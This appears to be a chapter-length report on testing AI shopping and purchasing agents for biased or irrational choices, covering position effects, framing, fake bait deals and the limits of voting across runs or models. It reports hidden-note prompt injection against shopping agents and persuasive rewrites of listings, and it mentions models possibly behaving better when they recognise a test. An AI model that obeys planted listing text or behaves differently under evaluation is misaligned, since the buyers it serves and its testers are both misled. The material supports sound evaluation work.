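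Models show the same bias when choosing between people. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of candidates. Most tended to prefer the candidate listed first in the prompt when selection was desirable, as with a promotion or a loan. A tester can run each pair in both orders, and a model that repeatedly picks whoever comes first is responding to position.

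The order of options can also affect which ones an agent inspects before it chooses. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that, in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, agents were less likely to inspect listings lower down the page, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. An agent that never opened supplier A's record can't choose A for the right reason. If the agent has to fetch its own information, the test should record what it opened as well as what it picked.

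Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with exactly one right answer. In one, the listings were identical except that one was cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper listing more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o missed it 25% of the time. A 10% discount cut the failures sharply. In a similar test, one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than the others, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials. Newer releases generally did better. Because a model may choose correctly when the difference in price or rating is large but fail when it is small, the tester should try several differences.

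#### Wording, anchors and hints

"On time 80% of the time" and "late 20% of the time" describe the same supplier, so no goal can justify changing the choice when only the wording changes. Both versions must give the same facts, which rules out "usually on time" because it removes information as well as changing the tone. An anchor must be a number that is irrelevant to the decision, such as the cost of an unrelated order. Last year's price for the same parts is unsuitable because it may be a reason to suspect a bad offer.

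Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of change in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Their software intercepts a web page and rewrites it before the agent sees it. It can change a price or a rating, or insert a persuasive phrase such as a claim of scarcity, an appeal to authority or a negative description. In more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents, these phrases consistently shifted choices, even between otherwise identical products. The agents reacted much more strongly than a comparison group of people.

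Reacting to a hint can be reasonable. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, an "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and to 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers assigned the label at random, but the agents could not know that, and a shop's real recommendation may carry information. A fair test of misleading hints therefore supplies enough facts to determine the answer without the hint. The supplier case does this because its table of prices and risks shows that A is cheapest on average, regardless of which supplier a colleague prefers.

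#### Choosing against pricing

A model may choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one it rejected. Testers usually look for this with pairs of gambles, such as a safe bet with a 90% chance of paying 10 and a long shot with a 30% chance of paying 40. Their expected values are 9 and 12. In the 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose the safe bet in such a pair but asked a higher selling price for the long shot.

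Suppose a model chooses the safe bet in a share c of runs and, in separate conversations, gives it the higher price in a share v of runs. The probability that a random choice and a random pair of prices disagree is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If c is 0.8 and v is 0.4, this comes to 0.56. Some of that may be random variation, since a model that tossed a coin in both tasks would score 0.5. The difference between c and v, here 0.4, is the smallest possible disagreement, however the choices are matched with the prices. The coin-tossing model would score zero on this second measure, apart from sampling error.

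In an experiment with 28 pairs of gambles and four recent models, the first measure averaged 48% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 31% at their highest. The second averaged 34% and 27% at those settings. Scatter therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble dominated the other, so they could compare gambles. They were mostly inconsistent when one gamble had a higher probability and the other had a larger payoff. Tests for an agent that both ranks suppliers and sets budgets should include both kinds of question.

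### Bait that looks too good

In November 2026, Slobodan Manic of the publication No Hacks sent nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a total of 6,156 trips to buy Christmas presents. He published the full study in No Hacks and describes it in Search Engine Journal. For each of six presents, he invented ten listings. One was a fake deal with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews, priced at a fifth to a quarter of the usual price. The fake scented candle, for example, cost $6, while the others cost $24 to $40. The agents could search the listings, ask the shopper a question, or buy. The fake was listed in 3,240 trips and absent from the rest.

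| Trips with the fake on the shelf | Share that bought it |
|---|---|
| All | 37% |
| Fake in first place | 65% |
| Fake in any other place | 34% |
| Shopper stated no preference | 19% |
| Shopper asked for the very best | 40% |
| Shopper asked for the best value | 53% |

The difference between first place and the other positions is 30 points, plus or minus about 5 by the formula above. That interval is somewhat too narrow because the formula assumes the trips are independent, even though they share the same six presents and nine models.

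Claude Haiku bought the fake in 60% of its trips, and Claude Opus bought it in none of 360. The usual formula for a confidence interval gives a width of zero when the count is zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly. A common substitute sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of trials, so Opus's true rate under these conditions could be as high as about 0.8%.

Whether buying the fake is irrational depends on the standard. The fake's listing shows the lowest price, the best rating and a huge number of reviews, so a rule based on those details would select it. The mistake is believing the listing. The purchase would count as irrational in the sense used here only if the task included a written rule against it, such as "do not buy at less than half the typical price without asking". Manic's shopping requests contained no such rule.

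The models' own doubts are stronger evidence of a fault. In 315 trips a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of them it bought the fake anyway. Claude Sonnet, for example, wrote that an air fryer's price could be a trap, then bought it because nothing else in the data supported the suspicion. Those 315 trips produced only ten questions, all about slipper sizes. The number of doubts may be higher, because some models do not reveal their reasoning. Searching the written reasons for words like "suspicious" would catch some purchases of fakes but miss any made without a stated doubt.

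The trips without the fake listing help explain why agents chose it. Each of the remaining listings had one distinguishing feature. Agents bought the one with a 4.9-star rating in 78% of purchases and the one with a genuinely lower price in 16%. They bought the one with a crossed-out "was" price, an anchor, once in 2,915 purchases. But the highly rated listing took so many purchases that a weak anchoring effect could have gone unnoticed. A separate shelf with two equally rated listings would be a more sensitive test. Across all 6,156 trips, a hidden note telling agents to pick a particular listing succeeded 14 times, always with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

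The study is limited because Manic's shops were imaginary and no money changed hands. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) points out that he reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, rather than through the companies' own apps, which may add checks. The fake also differed from its rivals in price, rating and number of reviews all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The 37% figure is an average over nine models and three requests, and a different mix would change it.

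### Searching for failing cases automatically

A person can write only a limited number of pairs, and some flaws may appear only when several changes are combined. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Stress Testing Black-Box LLM Planners*, used a program to look for such combinations. Adaptive stress testing searches for the conditions that make a system behave worst, using each result to guide the next attempt. It needs only the model's answers, so it works on systems whose internals are secret.

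The researchers froze a simulated motorway at one moment and asked a language model, acting as the driver, what to do. A program could make nine changes to the prompt, such as adding noise to the readings, shuffling the details or removing a sensor. These combine into 240 different prompts. For each new prompt, the program collected five answers and scored how undesirable they were. It then picked the next change using Monte Carlo tree search, which treats each sequence of changes as a path through a branching tree. The search mostly tries branches where earlier changes raised the score, but occasionally tries branches it has explored less.

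The score determines which flaws the program can find. Two of the scores measured how widely the five answers varied. Both are zero when all five agree, so an agent that always picked supplier B would look perfect on both. The third score was the negative of the average reward that the chosen actions earned in the simulator. It can find stable errors, but only if the tester can value each action. In the supplier case, the tester can use the gap in expected cost, which is 3,000 per order for the agent's usual mix of choices and 5,000 for an agent that always picks B.

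Chakraborty and colleagues ran full searches of 20 motorway scenes with one of the variation scores. In these searches, 61% of prompts drew three or more different actions from a small Llama model, 53% from Dolphin and 24% from Qwen. Shorter searches that covered about a quarter of the prompts gave 61%, 51% and 27%, and they conclude that partial searches are efficient. But a random quarter of the prompts should contain roughly the same shares, so these figures do not show that the guided search beats random sampling. They also estimate that a full search of 20 scenes needs 24,000 answers and would have cost about $95 with Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025. At that price, a tester with a few hundred possible prompts can try them all. Guided search makes more sense when there are many thousands of combinations.

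#### Keeping generated cases valid

A program that rewards bad answers may find prompts that have no good answer. Chakraborty and colleagues guard against this by having the program fill templates only with facts from the simulator, so it can't invent a car. But templates alone don't make a test of rationality fair, because a driver may have good reason to act differently if it no longer receives the other cars' positions or is told to drive aggressively.

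For the purchasing agent, the program should recalculate every supplier's expected cost after each change and discard cases where the two best suppliers are nearly tied. It should also confirm that exactly one supplier dominates each decoy, and reject any prompt that omits a price, a risk or the cost of a delay, since the agent needs all three. A person can then read a sample of the remaining cases for wording that a reasonable buyer might misunderstand.

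The search also tends to overestimate how often a prompt produces the flawed choice, because it picks the worst results from many small samples. Suppose the agent picks B 60% of the time whatever the prompt, and each prompt is run five times. The chance that all five answers are B is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so about 19 of 240 prompts would appear to make the agent choose B every time. The tester should rerun each of the worst cases a few hundred times and report only the new figures.

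### Objections to constructed cases

Constructed cases usually take place in invented settings, so an agent may behave differently at work. This is a bigger problem for rates than for comparisons. An agent that buys bait in 37% of simulated trips may do so far more or less often in a real shop. But if it buys the bait much more often when the bait comes first, position probably affects its choices elsewhere too, though perhaps by a different amount. More realistic material makes the tests closer to real use. Allouah and colleagues started from real Amazon listings, and the software that Cherep and colleagues built can alter any existing website. A company can go further and build cases from its own past decisions.

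A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Textbooks discuss classic gambles and decoy menus at length, so a model can recall the approved answer without being able to work it out in a new case. Testers can reduce this risk by using new figures and an ordinary business setting, and by mixing test cases with routine orders. A perfect score on one kind of bait can also mislead. Manic guesses that Anthropic trained Claude Opus to look for this sort of offer. If he is right, the model might still accept subtler bait, such as a 4.9 rating at half the usual price. Testers could check by offering bait of varying subtlety.

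When a test case has no clear right answer, a sensible choice can look like a mistake. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* describes another experiment by Wadi and Ma, in which eight models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information. With a vague goal, the models picked the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free, and in 29% when each request carried a simulated cost of $10. But $10 is a lot to pay for a detail about a bag of coffee, and an agent without a clear goal may be right to save the money. When the goal named the lowest price per weight, the share fell only from 94% to 83%. This smaller drop is better evidence of error, because the task had specified what counted as success.

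Finally, testers can only write cases for flaws they have thought of, and an automated search only combines the changes on its list. Sellers have a strong incentive to find the flaws that both miss. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model a product's features and its competitors' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description so that shopping agents would prefer the product, without inventing features. A single rewrite produced a statistically significant gain in a quarter of the combinations of product and agent, and the largest gain was 23.6 percentage points. A tester can use the same method, without naming a flaw in advance, by holding the suppliers' prices and risks constant, letting a model rewrite the text around B, and keeping any version that raises B's share in fresh runs.

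## Asking one model repeatedly and in different words

Test cases cover decisions prepared in advance. For a real decision, a user can also ask the model several times. Repeating the same prompt (repeated sampling) shows how much the choice varies between runs, and rewording the prompt (a prompt ensemble) shows how much the choice depends on the wording. Many users then take the most frequent answer and hope that the errors cancel out. In the supplier case, taking the most frequent answer would make the agent choose B more often.

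### Repeating the same prompt

To sample a decision repeatedly, a tester would take these steps:

1. Send identical text each time, in a fresh conversation, with the settings the agent uses at work.
2. Have a program read the chosen option from a fixed place in the answer.
3. Reject any answer that isn't on the menu. In the gene-selection task, Riasat found that models could return plausible gene names that did not appear in the input table.
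4. Count the unusable answers, and report them next to each option's share.

Unusable answers matter because they may not be a random selection. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) declined to score one batch of samples because 29% of the runs had hit a length limit. The other runs had finished quickly, and quick answers may differ from slow ones.

Even if a model makes the same choice in 20 runs, it could still choose something else in as many as 15% of further runs. Some models answer more consistently than others. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a test in which models read each of 20 records of an agent's work three times and named the step where the agent went wrong. Two GPT-6 models gave the same answer all three times on most records, while GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3 did so on fewer than half.

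### Writing prompts that differ in approach

Replacing "choose" with "select" leaves the model free to take the same shortcut to B. A more useful ensemble makes the model reach its decision by different routes while the facts, the options and the goal stay fixed. The results in this table are invented:

| Prompt | What the model has to do | Runs that chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Name the supplier with the lowest expected cost | 30 of 50 |
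| Reworded | Do the same, with the request phrased differently | 28 of 50 |
| Calculation first | Write out each supplier's expected cost, then name one | 6 of 50 |
| Hundred orders | Work out the bill for 100 orders from each supplier, late deliveries included, then name one | 4 of 50 |

The last prompt replaces probabilities with counts. A hundred orders from B cost 9.6 million plus 1 million for 20 late deliveries at 50,000 each, or 10.6 million. The same orders from A cost 10.1 million. Other prompts could have the model compare the suppliers two at a time, or state the strongest objection to each one before choosing. But asking which supplier is safest would change the goal, so a different answer would not reveal a fault.

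The tester should also shuffle the order of the suppliers in every prompt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that part of the agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options.

The tester compares the shares to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation. B's share across all four prompts is 34%. If wording made no difference, shares based on 50 runs would have a standard deviation of about √(0.34 × 0.66 / 50), or 7 points. The actual standard deviation is 28 points. The first two prompts differ by only 4 points, so nearly all of the effect comes from making the model calculate.

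### Comparing answers or merging them

Merging all 200 answers would give A, which is correct, but it would hide the most useful finding, that the model selects B in most runs with the direct prompt. If the agent uses that prompt at work, its owner needs to change the prompt. Testers should therefore compare the answers prompt by prompt before merging them.

Merging answers can also be worse than using one good prompt. If the direct, reworded and calculation prompts each supply one answer, B gets at least two of the three votes about 39% of the time, whereas the model picks B 12% of the time with the calculation prompt alone. Merging makes sense when the model has usually picked the right option with each prompt on cases with a known answer, and no single prompt is clearly the best.

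Experiments on merging answers have had mixed results. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes/no question. A single model then answered all three, and the majority answer was used. They tested six older models this way on three sets of questions. Voting scored higher than asking the original question in nine of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4's score, for example, rose from 69% to 82% on questions about medical research but fell from 75% to 70% on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

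Some of these differences probably come from the format of the answers. Llama 2 scored below 10% on most single interpretations, far worse than guessing, which suggests that the scoring program often could not detect a clear yes or no. A new interpretation can also change what the question means. Rosales and Miret judged a third of the questions they sampled from one set to be ambiguous, and a vote between readings may be reasonable for such questions. When a task has a written rule, two readings that lead to different choices are a reason to rewrite the task.

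### When a vote helps

Self-consistency means taking the most frequent answer from repeated samples. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper. They reasoned that several lines of thought can lead to the one right answer, while mistakes produce a variety of answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, reports an early success in which taking 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school arithmetic from 56.5% to 74.4%. It also states that accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples, which is true only when the right answer is the most likely one.

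The reason is easiest to see with two options. Let b be the probability that a single run picks B, and a = 1 − b the probability that it picks A. Start with an odd number of runs, 2m + 1, and add two more. The extra runs can change the winner only if one option leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. Subtracting the chance that B loses its lead from the chance that it gains one gives

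change in B's chance of winning = K × (ab)^(m+1) × (b − a),

where K is the number of ways to choose m runs out of 2m + 1. Every factor except the last is positive. If b is larger than a, each extra pair of runs helps B, whether or not B is the right answer.

| Runs in the vote | Chance that B wins | Expected cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 104,000 |
| 5 | 68% | 104,413 |
| 25 | 85% | 105,231 |

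The 25-run vote uses 25 times as much computing as a single answer and adds 1,231 to the expected cost of each order. It also makes the agent look more dependable, because the agent changes its choice less often. If the shares were reversed, with A at 60%, the same vote would pick the right supplier 85% of the time.

With three or more options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority, so voting can help even a model that is usually wrong. Suppose A is right, and the model picks A in 40% of runs, B in 35% and C in 25%. A large enough vote will select A, but because A leads B by only 5 percentage points, the tester would need about 800 runs per vote for A to beat B 95% of the time.

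### Votes that make most answers worse

Voting over repeated runs helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right and hurts where it is wrong. A set of questions usually contains both kinds, so average accuracy can hide the harm. Bahuguna measured both effects on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times. A question counted as harmed if a 64-run vote was less accurate than a single run.

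| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions harmed by voting | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one run | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64-run vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and fixed them before analysing the other 151, where the harm rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

Average accuracy rose because the gains were larger than the losses. If the right answer to a question appears in 10% of runs, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If it appears in 30% and the three wrong answers share the rest equally, voting over many runs can raise accuracy by almost 70 points. The largest gains in the study were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

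The harm rates are less dramatic than they sound, and Qwen's results are stronger evidence than Llama's. With about 64 samples per question, a 64-run vote uses nearly all of them, so whether the vote is right or wrong is usually fixed. A question counts as harmed whenever the vote is wrong and at least one sample was right, even if the right answer appeared only once. Llama's vote was wrong on about 69% of questions, and almost all of those wrong votes count as harm. Llama's single answers were also barely better than guessing, which would score 25%.

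#### Trying to predict the harmful votes

A user could avoid the harm by voting only where it helps. If someone who knew the answers chose the best number of runs for each question, accuracy would reach 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are somewhat too high, because the same samples were used to choose the number of runs and to measure accuracy. Bahuguna tested whether a user without the answers could get part of this gain.

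The first method used agreement. It drew eight samples and accepted the leading answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise held the full vote. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting. The method did use fewer samples, about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. No other setting that Bahuguna tried improved accuracy by a meaningful amount. The share of correct votes at each level of agreement helps explain the failure:

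| Share of runs behind the leading answer | Qwen: leading answer correct | Llama: leading answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

When Qwen's repeated answers strongly agreed, they were more likely to be correct, but they were still wrong almost half the time. For Llama, strong agreement had no clear relation to accuracy.

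The second method used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Low entropy means that one token is much more likely than the rest. The method accepted the leading answer from four samples if their average entropy was low, and otherwise held the full vote. This also gave no useful gain over always voting. Answers averaged 602 tokens, and only one token in each named the chosen option, so the average entropy mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

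Bahuguna therefore examined the model's confidence in the single token that named the option. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically rated its chosen letter at least 780 million times as likely as the next most likely one. Across different questions, this confidence was slightly higher for right answers. Among conflicting answers to the same question, it did not detectably differ between right and wrong ones. Each sample's answer appears to have been fixed before that token, though the experiment could not observe when.

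These results cover one set of questions and two small models that do not reason at length. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of space before they answered.

### What wrong agreement consists of

Bahuguna found no explanation for the failure of agreement. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers a stable preference could produce. It used samples that Ding had collected from 53 participants in a graduate computing course. The participants gave GPQA questions and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, to three sizes of GPT-4.1. Each batch contained 50 answers to one question.

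Their agreement index uses only batches in which the most frequent answer was wrong. It takes the average share of answers that went to the winner and divides it by

d = (1 − p) / (C − 1),

where p is the accuracy of single answers and C is the number of options. This is the share each wrong option would get if errors were spread evenly. For the largest GPT-4.1 model on GPQA, p was 0.474 and C was 4, so d was 0.175. The index was 4.94, which means that the wrong winners had about 87% of the answers on average.

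Zhang, Tang and colleagues then simulated what a fixed preference alone would produce:

1. Set aside one wrong batch. From the other batches for that question, estimate how often the model is right and how often it gives each wrong answer.
2. Draw 50 simulated answers independently with those probabilities.
3. Keep the simulated batch if its most frequent answer is wrong.
4. Repeat many times, and divide the average agreement in the simulated batches by the average in the real ones.

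A ratio near 1 means a stable preference for particular wrong answers is enough to explain the observed agreement. In the supplier case, the model picks B in 60% of single runs. If that preference is fixed, B should average 72% of the runs in the five-run votes it wins, because those are the votes where B happened to do well. If the observed average in those votes were 85%, the ratio would be 0.72 / 0.85, or about 0.85, and a fixed preference would not fully explain the agreement.

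| Models | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Five open-weight models | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

When the largest GPT-4.1 model's winning answer on GPQA was wrong, that option received 87% of the answers. It would have received about 38% if errors were spread evenly and about 79% if the model had a fixed preference. An attractive wrong option is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement. Further simulations confirmed that the values slightly above 1 come from estimating each preference from few batches. The method does not explain why the model has the preference.

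The gap between the two groups of models is hard to interpret because the sampling also differed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues gave the open-weight models one prompt at one temperature. The course participants wrote their own prompts for GPT-4.1, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. If different participants' wordings lead the model to different wrong answers, the answers within each participant's batch will agree more often than a single shared preference predicts. A simulation that let the preference vary between batches produced more than enough agreement on AIME. The gap could come from the prompts, the models or both. Running GPT-4.1 with one fixed prompt would help separate them.

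The same data show that a consistent answer to a repeated prompt may not hold in another set-up. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-run batches in which GPT-4.1 mini answered the same question for different participants. The most frequent answer differed in 40% of the GPQA pairs and 82% of the AIME pairs. Even when at least 98% of one GPQA batch agreed, the other batch had a different most frequent answer 17% of the time. Riasat likewise found that a model could be almost perfectly consistent when a prompt was repeated and still be very sensitive to small changes in wording.

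### Reasoning models and recent frontier models

Reasoning makes errors rarer, but the errors that remain agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, showed this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without any other change. Each version answered questions from five sets eight times. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, would match:

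Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them gave the answer a. If a model gives six wrong answers and four of them are the same while the other two are unique, the result is 12/30, or 0.4.

This probability rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Among questions on which both versions made errors, it rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions, so a different mix of questions does not fully explain the change. But the average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, so voting could do harm on fewer questions. On the main mathematics set, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning.

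Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting each vote by the model's confidence, using eight open-weight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat an unweighted vote. The weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

For frontier models, repeated sampling often changes little. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered questions from the American law school admission test five times each. On the larger of two question sets, frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions. When they were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer every time. Voting among the five answers corrected only 18 of GPT-5's 1,037 answers and made no right answer wrong. Voting raised small models' accuracy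 by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points, but for one of them it made 58 right answers wrong while correcting 98.

Many wrong answers also stay the same when the question is varied. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions. They changed each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrase, translation, reordered options and irrelevant additions, and made three variants of each kind. They scored the consistency of the answers to the original and its variants from 0 to 1. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and 77.7% of those were the same in every variant, so requiring perfect consistency would not have caught them.

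Consistency still helps identify errors. Keeping only the answers that scored at least 0.8, about 90% of the total, cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. Those answers contained 60% of the errors, compared with the roughly 90% expected if consistency were unrelated to accuracy. The 23,170 results come from the same 800 questions, so they are less extensive evidence than results from 23,170 separate questions would be. Most of the changes affected how a question was presented without giving the model a new method. A prompt that forces a calculation might expose errors that a paraphrase does not.

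Agreement between answers was a weaker guide to accuracy on harder questions with an older model. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed. At the same level of agreement, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 39% of questions with a direct prompt and 28% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In a small repeat of the test that recorded the model versions, the larger model's answers again agreed more often than the mini model's but were no more accurate.

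### Reading agreement as graded evidence

A user can treat agreement as evidence that changes the odds of a right choice by a measurable amount:

odds after = odds before × (share of right choices at this level of agreement) / (share of wrong choices at this level).

In the financial questions, low consistency was much stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than high consistency was that it was right. The models gave about 10.5 right answers for every wrong one. Consistency was at least 0.8 for 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones, so high consistency multiplied these odds by about 1.5, raising them to 16 to 1. It was below 0.8 for only 7.5% of right answers but 39.8% of wrong ones, so low consistency divided the odds by about 5, reducing them to 2 to 1.

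The multiplier depends on the model and the task. GPT-4.1's votes were right on 48% of the GPQA questions overall and on 52% of those with at least 80% agreement, so strong agreement multiplied the odds by only about 1.2. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring the errors that remain at high consistency on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field. For the purchasing agent, the procedure would be:

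1. Collect past orders for which the supplier with the lowest expected cost is known.
2. Run each order through the same prompts, with the same number of repetitions, that the agent will use at work.
3. Record the most frequent choice, its share within each prompt, and whether the prompts agree.
4. Calculate the multiplier for high and low agreement, with an interval. If 6 of 100 high-agreement choices are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.
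5. When the runs or prompts disagree on a new order, recalculate the costs instead of following the majority.
6. Repeat the measurement after any change to the model or the prompts.

Until the buyer has such a sample, the cautious multiplier for high agreement is 1, so 25 answers in favour of B are no stronger evidence than one.

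## Asking several different models

Asking one model the same question repeatedly won't remove its steady preference for a flawed option, but another model may not share that preference. Asking several different models separately can therefore expose a preference that only one of them has. The purchasing agent picks supplier B in 60% of runs. If another model given the same table picks A in 95% of runs and B in the rest, the two will disagree on about 59% of orders, and each disagreement gives the buyer a reason to redo the calculation.

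A panel can't expose a preference that all its members share. If five different models each pick B 60% of the time, B wins the majority vote 68% of the time, the same as when one agent answers five times. The value of a panel therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistake on the same case.

### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of voices

The usual argument for panels comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three, 84% on a panel of five, and 95% on a panel of fifteen. If each voter's chance is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) points out that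 with four options the threshold falls to one in four if the three wrong ones are equally attractive.

Independence does most of the work in this argument. Its importance is easiest to see with averages. Suppose n models each estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average estimate is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

An average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voices:

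m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Error correlation r | 5 models count as | 15 models count as | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Fifteen models with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that above 1.7. This calculation also leaves out any bias the models share. If they all overestimate by 10%, their average will also be 10% too high.

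For votes the formula is only a rough guide, because it uses only correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of questions, with no correlation between any two of them. The formula gives three voices, but the majority's accuracy can still vary. If all three models are wrong on 9% of questions, exactly two are right on 63%, and all three are right on 28%, the majority is right 91% of the time. If instead exactly one is right on 27% of questions, exactly two on 36%, and all three on 37%, the majority is right only 73% of the time.

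Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit that applies directly to yes/no answers. They give each model a hidden score for each question. One part of the score is common to all the models and reflects the question's difficulty, and the other part is the model's own. The model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If every model has accuracy a and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

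Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Models with 80% accuracy and a hidden correlation of 0.75 can't get below an error rate of about 17%, however many of them vote. At 0.45 the limit is about 10%. On medical questions Turkmen and colleagues estimated correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between models from one family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. These are correlations between hidden scores, so a tester can't substitute the correlation between right and wrong answers.

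### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards to measure how often a pair of models gives the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

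On HuggingFace, models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two average models from different companies matched on about 60% of their joint errors, compared with a fitted figure of about 74% for two models one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of their joint errors, although neither company had announced a connection.

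However, random wrong answers are a weak baseline. If a question has one tempting wrong option, models can all choose it without any shared training. Accurate models may also give the same wrong answer more often because the questions they still fail are misleading or have a mistake in the answer key. A buyer who wants to avoid supplier B doesn't need to know the cause, since a panel will miss a shared error whatever produced it.

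Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the gap may not be error, because good judges would also agree to reject unsuitable applicants.

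#### A vote below the best member

More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote scored 0.843. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and three others also beat the vote. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. Including questions that only one model failed would inflate this average, because each would count as 100% agreement.

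The vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 0.746, so it would have helped a buyer who didn't know which model was best. In that respect, Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help. They attribute the result to shared errors, but the vote also fell short of Gemini because the two weakest models, which scored below 0.6, had votes that counted as much as Gemini's.

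At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues take the models' figure as a sign of knowledge that the vote failed to use, but it is weak evidence that anyone could pick out the right answer.

#### Averages of estimates

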